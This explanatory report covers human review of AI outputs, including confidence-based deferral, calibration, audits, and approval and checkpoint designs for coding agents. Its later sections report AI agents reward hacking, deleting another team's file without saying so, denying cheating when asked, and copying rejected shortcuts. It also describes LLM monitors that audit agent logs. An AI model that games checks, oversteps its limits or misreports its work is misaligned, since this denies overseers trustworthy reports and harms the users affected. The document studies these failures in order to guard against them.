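Some of these failures look fixable. The scoring guide told raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models saw this guide but often focused on that anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs of proposals that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion.

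This test measures agreement with a small group of people, so a low score doesn't prove that a model has poor research judgment. Baig and colleagues note that other researchers measure research judgment by citation counts, publication or the results of experiments. A laboratory that wants to know which proposals its staff would approve needs a test of agreement, but when experiments can settle which ideas will work, a test based on their results is more useful for finding that out.

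### Sending doubtful texts to people

Reviewers can't read everything, so many organisations want them to focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Deferral uses the model's confidence scores to select those outputs for review. The "undecided" output in Europe's draft rules for drug factories would work this way.

Suppose a department's model sorts 10,000 letters and mislabels 800 of them. The software ranks the letters by confidence score, sends the 20% with the lowest scores to staff and accepts the model's labels for the other 8,000. If the scores are informative, the 2,000 letters sent to staff might contain 70% of the errors, or 560, leaving 240 errors among the accepted letters, an error rate of 3%. If the scores are uninformative, the 2,000 letters contain only 20% of the errors, and 8% of the accepted letters are wrong, the same rate as for all 10,000.

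The staff will also make mistakes. The last row of the table assumes that they correct 60% of the errors they see and change 2% of the correct labels to wrong ones.

| | Informative scores | Uninformative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 2,000 letters sent to staff | 560 (28%) | 160 (8%) |
| Errors among the 8,000 accepted letters | 240 (3%) | 640 (8%) |
| Errors among all 10,000 after review | 493 (4.9%) | 741 (7.4%) |

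The department would be wrong to advertise an error rate of 3%, because that figure covers only the letters nobody checked. Informative scores also help staff find errors, because more than a quarter of the letters sent to them are mislabelled. People find errors more easily when errors are common, as they did with cancers in mammograms. But the letters that are hard for a model to classify are probably often ones that people also disagree about, so staff may find it hard to decide on the right label.

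Yorke tested a deferral rule that flagged every output with a score below 0.99 for review. In the main configuration, it flagged 36.0% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. The flagged outputs contained about 65% of the labels that differed from the coders'. In the configuration that reasoned step by step before answering, the same rule flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, compared with 68.5% overall. Across all eight configurations, the flagged share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, so a policy that staff will review uncertain outputs could mean reading anywhere from about 11 to nearly 500 of the 1,200 questions.

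Much of this may come from how Yorke's software extracted the score. It took the highest probability the model gave to any topic at one position in its output, and when the model reasoned first, that position could come before the final answer. The result is therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident, but it is still a useful warning because newer models usually reason before they answer. A department should set the cut-off separately for each configuration, using texts people have already labelled, and check it again after any change.

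### What a confidence score can guarantee

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of outputs with a score of 90% should be correct. Neural networks can be accurate and still poorly calibrated (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, *Unequal Uncertainty*, 2026).

Calibration alone does not make a score useful for deferral. In the letter example, a model that gave every letter a score of 92% would be perfectly calibrated, since 92% of its labels are right, but nobody could use the scores to find the doubtful ones. A model with the same accuracy whose scores all lay between 98% and 99.9% would be badly overconfident, but its lowest scores might still identify most of the errors.

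When there are only two possible labels, Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy. If the model gives one label a probability of p, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With two labels, the entropy of a model's prediction is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when it gives each label 50%. A cut-off of 0.47 bits would defer to a human every case in which the model's probability for a given label is between about 10% and 90%. This makes sense only if the probabilities are roughly calibrated, because otherwise predictions stated at 95% might be right only 70% of the time.

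A team can get a statistical guarantee about the error rate without trusting the model's scores. It fixes a cut-off, applies it to a random sample of texts that people have labelled and the model hasn't trained on, and counts the errors among the outputs above the cut-off. If 1,000 such outputs contain 20 errors, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate above the cut-off is below 2.9%. If the team tries many cut-offs and keeps the best, it needs a stricter calculation, because the best one may have done well by luck.

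Another method, conformal prediction, gives each text a set of possible labels instead of one. To include the human label at least 90% of the time, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Take 999 texts with human labels and record the probability the model gave to the human label for each.
2. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 900th as the cut-off.
3. For each new text, list every label whose probability reaches the cut-off.

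This works even with a bad model, though the lists will be longer. For the refuge question, the list might be "Law and Crime" and "Social Welfare", and a person could choose between them or record both. A text with only one label on its list could go through without review.

But the 90% is an average over all texts and may not hold for those that skip review. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new texts get a single label and skip review. If all 100 permitted misses are among them, only 300 of the 400 labels, or 75%, will match the human ones. A team that wants a guarantee for the labels it accepts unchecked should test those labels directly, as in the first method.

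Both methods assume that the labelled texts and the new texts are as alike as random draws from the same collection. Questions to prime ministers up to 2008, for example, would be a poor sample for classifying questions from 2026. Neither method gives a guarantee about any particular text. If the human labels are debatable, the guarantee covers only how often the model will match those labels.

### Who gets deferred

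Deferral can burden some groups more than others. Sargeant and colleagues explain that models tend to be less certain about people who are under-represented in the training data, such as borrowers with incomplete credit histories. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them from a minority, and sends 20% of applications to staff. If the model is uncertain about half of the minority applicants, 500 of them will wait for a loan officer, along with 1,500 majority applicants, or 17% of the majority. Minority applicants would be three times as likely to face the delay and to have their result depend on which officer reviews their application.

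Scores that are calibrated overall may not be calibrated within each group. They may then understate how reliable the model's predictions about minority applicants are, and recalibrating the model would remove some of the burden. Where those predictions really are less reliable, the lender could defer the same share of applicants from each group, but it would accept more unreliable predictions about the minority.

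Whether deferral harms the people it singles out depends on whether staff judge their cases more accurately than the model. Sargeant and colleagues argue that organisations often assume staff are more accurate without good reason. A loan officer has no more information than the model about whether an applicant will lose their job next year, but may be able to ask about a gap in the records. If staff are more accurate on such cases, deferral could benefit the minority despite the wait.

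As an alternative, Sargeant and colleagues consider showing staff every prediction and marking the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. They argue that both designs risk unlawful discrimination in the UK, but that flags are easier to defend under the Equality Act 2010 because every case still gets the benefit of a prediction. They are unsure whether flags lead to better decisions. The knee study gives some reason for doubt, since the AI still misled clinicians who were shown that its confidence was low.

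### Audits, second coders and scoring guides

Deferral never sends a person the errors the model is confident about, but a random audit can find some of them. If staff check 300 of the 8,000 accepted letters and 3% are wrong, they will find about nine errors and can estimate that the true rate is between 1.6% and 5.6%. The audit corrects only nine of the 240 errors, so it is more useful for measuring a system than for fixing it. A department with time to read 2,000 letters might sensibly read the 1,700 the model is least confident about and a random sample of 300 from the rest. Staff should label the audited letters without seeing the model's answers.

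For important texts, two coders can label each one separately, and an adjudicator can settle any disagreements. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each of the three people is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Both coders will be wrong on 1% of texts. They will disagree on 18%, and the adjudicator will get a tenth of those wrong, which adds 1.8%. The final error rate is 2.8%, but 10,000 texts require 21,800 readings. If the coders tend to misread the same texts, the adjudicator won't see those errors.

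A model could replace one of the two coders, which would nearly halve the human work if the model rarely disagreed with the remaining coder. Yorke's main configuration disagreed with the human label on about 30% of questions, so the adjudicator would have had many disagreements to settle. The adjudicator should not know which label is the model's. On a question like the one about the refuge, the adjudicator is choosing between labels rather than correcting a mistake, so the department should keep both original labels so that others can later see how contested the result was.

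A written scoring guide can settle some of these choices in advance. If the guide had a rule that a request for money belongs under the service that would receive it, coders would put the refuge under Social Welfare every time. Labels would be more consistent, and outsiders could see the rule and object to it. But coders who follow a bad rule will agree on the wrong label. A guide also helps less where people differ about facts or priorities. In the TASTE study, the researchers had a guide, and their first judgments agreed only 53% of the time.

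Finally, a department can relabel the texts in several reasonable ways and check whether its conclusion changes. This doesn't require knowing the right label for any text. When Yorke used the sample to estimate what all 9,061 questions in the archive were about, the same five topics ranked highest in every configuration. Government operations ranked first in five configurations and international affairs in the other three. A report could therefore safely name the five most common topics, but not say which was the most common. Repeating the test with unchanged settings would not have revealed the change in first place, because the order was the same in all five repeats.

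A conclusion can also stay the same under every relabelling and still conflict with the human coding. The coders put 60 questions under public lands. The eight configurations gave those questions 480 labels in total, and 440 of the labels were for another topic, most often international affairs or government operations. A department using any of the eight would therefore underestimate how often MPs had asked about public lands, at least as the coders understood the term. It would discover this only by having people label some of the questions.

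## Approvals, checkpoints and audits for AI agents on open-ended work

A model that sorts letters gives each one a label, which a person can check in a minute. A coding agent asked in one sentence to fix a bug may read dozens of files, edit several, run commands and test the result. The user rarely mentions everything that matters, such as which files to leave alone. Tests can show that the program runs, but they often can't show that the change is what the user wanted.

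For open-ended work, the requirement usually comes from the user, not a regulator. It resembles a per-case duty because the user wants this particular job done properly, regardless of how well the agent performs on average, but nobody has fully specified what "properly" means.

### How errors accumulate

If an agent has probability p of getting each step of a job right, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, the chance that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it has about an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without error and about a 37% chance of completing 100. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without error, it would need to be about 99.99% reliable on each step.

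Real agents do better than this when they can correct their mistakes. A coding agent that runs its program and gets an error message can fix the fault. If one step in 100 goes wrong and the agent repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. But the agent can repair a mistake only if something reveals it, and a script that deletes the wrong records may run without an error message.

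Errors also cluster in particular tasks. METR, which measures what AI models can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50%. A second attempt at each task would raise that to about 58%, compared with 75% if every task had the same 50% chance of success. Somebody would still have to recognise which attempt had worked.

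The simple formula also does not account for misunderstandings. An agent that misreads the request in its first step can carry out the next 99 steps perfectly and still deliver something useless. A step-by-step check would rate that agent 99% accurate.

### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", which METR uses to summarise how well agents handle long tasks. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they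 complete.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. A model with a 27-hour horizon should still fail about half of the tasks of that length.

A user who needs 99% reliability can't work out the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon alone. METR also publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because those would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Any estimate of the 99% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The table compares two ways of extending these figures.

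| Success rate | If the agent fails at a constant rate per minute of task | If a curve of METR's type passes through both published figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

The constant rate already overestimates the 80% horizon, which suggests that GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often than it would if failures simply accumulated with task length. Extrapolating from a curve of the same shape as GPT-5's gives a model with a 27-hour horizon a 99% horizon of about six minutes. This estimate may be unreliable because a smooth curve fits short tasks badly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The 50% horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's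 time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would barely change the doubling time.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead. OpenAI's figures for its internal work, from *Research acceleration* (2026), are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at 80% success, the horizon estimated from METR's data is 33 times as long as the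 one OpenAI observed on its own work. Naam estimated the METR figure through another index of model ability, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a large gap is consistent with METR's warning about messier tasks.

A time horizon also counts every failure equally, whether the agent stops and reports that it is stuck or deletes a customer's files. The user can tolerate many failures of the first kind and perhaps none of the second, so people who oversee agents need to know how much harm failures cause as well as how often they happen.

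### Where a person can step in

The table compares eight ways to involve a person in an agent's work.

| Design | What the person sees | What it can catch | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Each command before it runs | A plainly dangerous command | Constant interruptions | The person approves from habit |
| Approving only irreversible or costly actions | A few commands, such as deletions and payments | Damage that nobody could undo | Deciding which actions count | A harmful action isn't on the list |
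| Approving a plan first | The steps the agent intends to take | A misunderstood request | Reading time before any work starts | The plan is vague, or the agent departs from it |
| Checkpoints | A finished part of the work | Errors that later steps would build on | Delay while somebody inspects it | Each part looks fine by itself |
| The agent asks when instructions are unclear | A question | An ambiguity the agent has detected | Somebody has to be there to answer | The agent is confidently wrong and doesn't ask |
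| Interruption | A running record of the work | Work that is visibly going wrong | Continuous attention | The person looks away or acts too late |
| Automatic tests, with people on the exceptions | Only the results that fail a test | Any error that somebody wrote a test for | Writing and maintaining the tests | The work passes but isn't what the user wanted |
| Audit afterwards | The result and a log of the work | Hidden shortcuts, and patterns across many jobs | Reading long logs | The damage is already done |

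Checkpoints address the accumulation of errors most directly. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time, and a person inspects the work after every 20 steps. Each 20-step stretch has an 82% chance of being right. If the person spots every faulty stretch and the agent redoes it, the job takes about 122 steps on average. If the person looked only at the end, the agent would have to redo the whole job after any error, and would need about 273 steps on average. A reviewer who spots only 70% of faulty stretches would still raise the chance of a fully correct job from 37% without review to 72%. The gain will be smaller if the agent tends to repeat its mistakes, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours.

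Companies can also limit damage without requiring a person to approve the agent's actions. They can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach anything important, or have it work on a copy of the data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new ability the agent needs. A backup is often the easiest precaution, and it lets people undo many actions that would otherwise be permanent.

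### "Tidy up the customer database"

Suppose a manager at a shop with 50,000 customer records asks an agent to "tidy up the customer database". The manager wants duplicates removed and phone numbers put in one format. The agent also takes "tidy" to include deleting the records of 2,000 customers who haven't ordered for five years, some of whom still have valid warranties. It finds 1,200 pairs of records with the same name and address and treats them as duplicates, but 24 of the pairs belong to two different people, such as a father and son.

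If the manager approves every action, the agent might ask for permission 150 times in an afternoon. At 20 seconds each, that takes 50 minutes. The deletion appears as a readable command, and a manager who is paying attention will refuse it, but it might come after 116 harmless requests to read files or count records. The manager is even less likely to catch the bad merges, because one command runs a script that merges all 1,200 pairs. A single approval covers every merge, and the prompt shows the script's name rather than the customers' names.

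If the manager must approve a plan first, the agent proposes to merge duplicates, reformat phone numbers and delete inactive customers. The manager crosses out the deletion within a couple of minutes. The merge still looks sensible, because the plan doesn't mention fathers and sons. A better plan would include examples, but 20 randomly chosen pairs would have only a one in three chance of including any of the 24 bad merges. The manager would need to look at about 140 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it.

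With automatic tests, a person looks at the work only if a test fails. Suppose the shop requires every phone number to have a valid format, every order to belong to a customer, no two records to share a name and address, and the number of records to fall by no more than 10%. The tests check all 50,000 phone numbers, which no manager would do. When the agent deletes the inactive customers, their old orders no longer belong to anyone, and the second test fails. The agent could bring the problem to the manager, or it could pass the test by deleting the old orders too, which would destroy the warranty records. The database would lose 3,200 customer records in all, or 6.4%, which is within the limit. The test for duplicates makes the other problem worse, because a father and son with the same name and address can't both stay in the database unless the agent alters one of their records.

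For this job, the shop would probably do best to approve a plan, let the agent work on a copy, and have a person review the proposed merges and deletions before the copy replaces the original. If the manager had to approve all 150 commands, they would spend more time and see less of what was about to change.

Users often seem to complain that agents do more than they were asked. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from public posts by software developers. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people don't post about jobs that went well, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. But they suggest that users should worry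 at least as much about an agent doing too much as about it failing to finish.

### Whether approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's engineers write that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so a prompt every two minutes would mean 600 decisions a week.

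Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people approve 97% of these prompts. Like a low override rate, this doesn't prove that they are careless, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Better evidence comes from its comparison of manual review with "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action can go ahead without asking the user. Auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure Anthropic tested, and in August 2026 the company made it the default on most of its plans. Customers get more work done when the agent doesn't have to wait, and business teams using auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in the result, and an independent comparison would be more convincing.

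The evidence supports the view that asking users to approve every action protects them poorly, but there is still a good case for asking about a few actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful, and four of those five are among 50 actions that would be hard to undo. Asking for approval of only those 50 would let the user review four of the five harmful actions with 50 prompts instead of 1,000.

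| | Prompt for every action | Prompt only for the 50 hard-to-undo actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among the prompts | 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) | 4 in 50 (8%) |
| Share the user catches (assumed) | 40% | 80% |
| Harmful actions caught | 2 | 3.2 |
| Time needed | 2.8 hours at 10 seconds each | 50 minutes at one minute each |

The catch rates are invented, but selective prompts would do better whenever the user caught more than half of the harmful actions among the 50. That seems likely with six times as long to consider each prompt. The user would also see a harmful action about every dozen prompts instead of once in 200, which may help, since radiologists find a larger share of cancers when cancers are less rare. An experiment that measured what users catch under each design would be better evidence than either argument. Anthropic's figures don't provide that comparison because auto mode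 takes most decisions away from the user.

Selective approval prompts depend on somebody choosing the right actions to flag. Almost anyone would flag deleting 2,000 customers, but they might not flag merging records, which becomes hard to reverse once new orders arrive under the merged names. The prompt's wording also matters. A manager can evaluate "Delete 2,000 customers, 140 of whom have valid warranties" but may not be able to evaluate the raw database command.

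### Asking and interrupting

Users who know Claude Code well tend to stop approving each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. Among users with around 750 sessions or more, the share was over 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

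It makes sense that the two figures rise together, because a person who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it runs, while someone who has switched approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. Trust may not explain all of the difference. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may have taken a while to change their settings. The study also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

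Interrupting an agent works best when its turns are short. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user could wait and read the result. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch a screen closely for that long, and drivers supervising automated cars have failed at a similar task. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, which is another reason to keep a backup.

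An agent that asks a question when its instructions are unclear saves the user from having to notice the problem. This is a kind of deferral, like a driverless car contacting a remote worker. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. That is a good sign, but a count of questions doesn't measure whether they were the right ones. In the database example, an agent could ask which phone format to use and then delete 2,000 customer records without asking about the deletion.

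A company could test how well an agent asks for clarification by giving it requests with a known ambiguity, then counting how often it asks about the ambiguity and how often it asks about things the instructions already settle. Too many questions would recreate approval fatigue. An agent that gets stuck at midnight may also have to wait until morning for an answer. If the user allows it to continue on its best guess, it should at least record the guess and choose actions the user can reverse.

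### When a finished task was not done as asked

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

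The table gives results for six of the 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The last column is calculated on the assumption that tasks are independent and that the agent cheats as often in use as in the test.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 57% |
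| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99% |

The differences are large enough that the choice of model may matter more than any approval prompt. But the rates are averages over 25 scenarios, and a company whose work offers more or fewer tempting shortcuts could get quite different results.

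In one of the tests, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. A check that only measured free space would have missed the problem. The person who made the request would also have missed it on a quick look, because they would have seen plenty of free space and had no reason to think of the other team.

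Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated may not help either. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. SWE-bench is a set of real faults from public software projects, with tests that check whether a change fixes them. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or departures from the project's conventions. Maintainers reject some human-written changes too, so the use of AI doesn't explain all of these rejections. But if half of the passing changes are unacceptable,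 a company that has people review only the changes that fail tests will accept a lot of work that an expert reviewer would have rejected. The rejections do not show how many faults the maintainers missed.

Tests can also encourage shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down.

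A company with several agents on one project should refuse to use rejected shortcuts and also remove them from the record the agents share. It could also hide some of its tests from the agents. An agent can't tailor its code to a test it has never seen, although it can still misunderstand the request.

### What an audit has to read

An auditor who looks only at the finished work will miss a file the agent deleted while working. The AI Security Institute instead had a language model read all of each agent's reasoning and actions. It counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. The researchers tested this monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. They describe their cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor could overlook some cases.

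METR's tasks have clear success criteria and automatic scoring, but it doesn't rely on the automatic scores alone. Before it publishes a time horizon, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. The whole evaluation covers about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Companies can estimate how much staff time they would need to review agents' logs. Suppose agents complete 1,000 jobs a month and cheat in 41 of them, the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's tests, and each log takes 20 minutes to read. In 27 hours, an employee could read 81 logs chosen at random and would find about three cheats. A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest jobs would also select about 81 logs, but 33 of them would contain a cheat. The company would still need to read a small random sample of the unflagged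 logs to find out what kinds of cheating the monitor misses.

The auditor also needs the original request, and any plan the user approved, to compare with the log. Deleting 2,000 inactive customer records is correct if the manager asked for it and a serious error otherwise, but the log of commands looks the same in both cases. If audits are monthly, the company should keep its backups for longer than a month, or it may discover the missing records when it no longer has a backup to restore them from.
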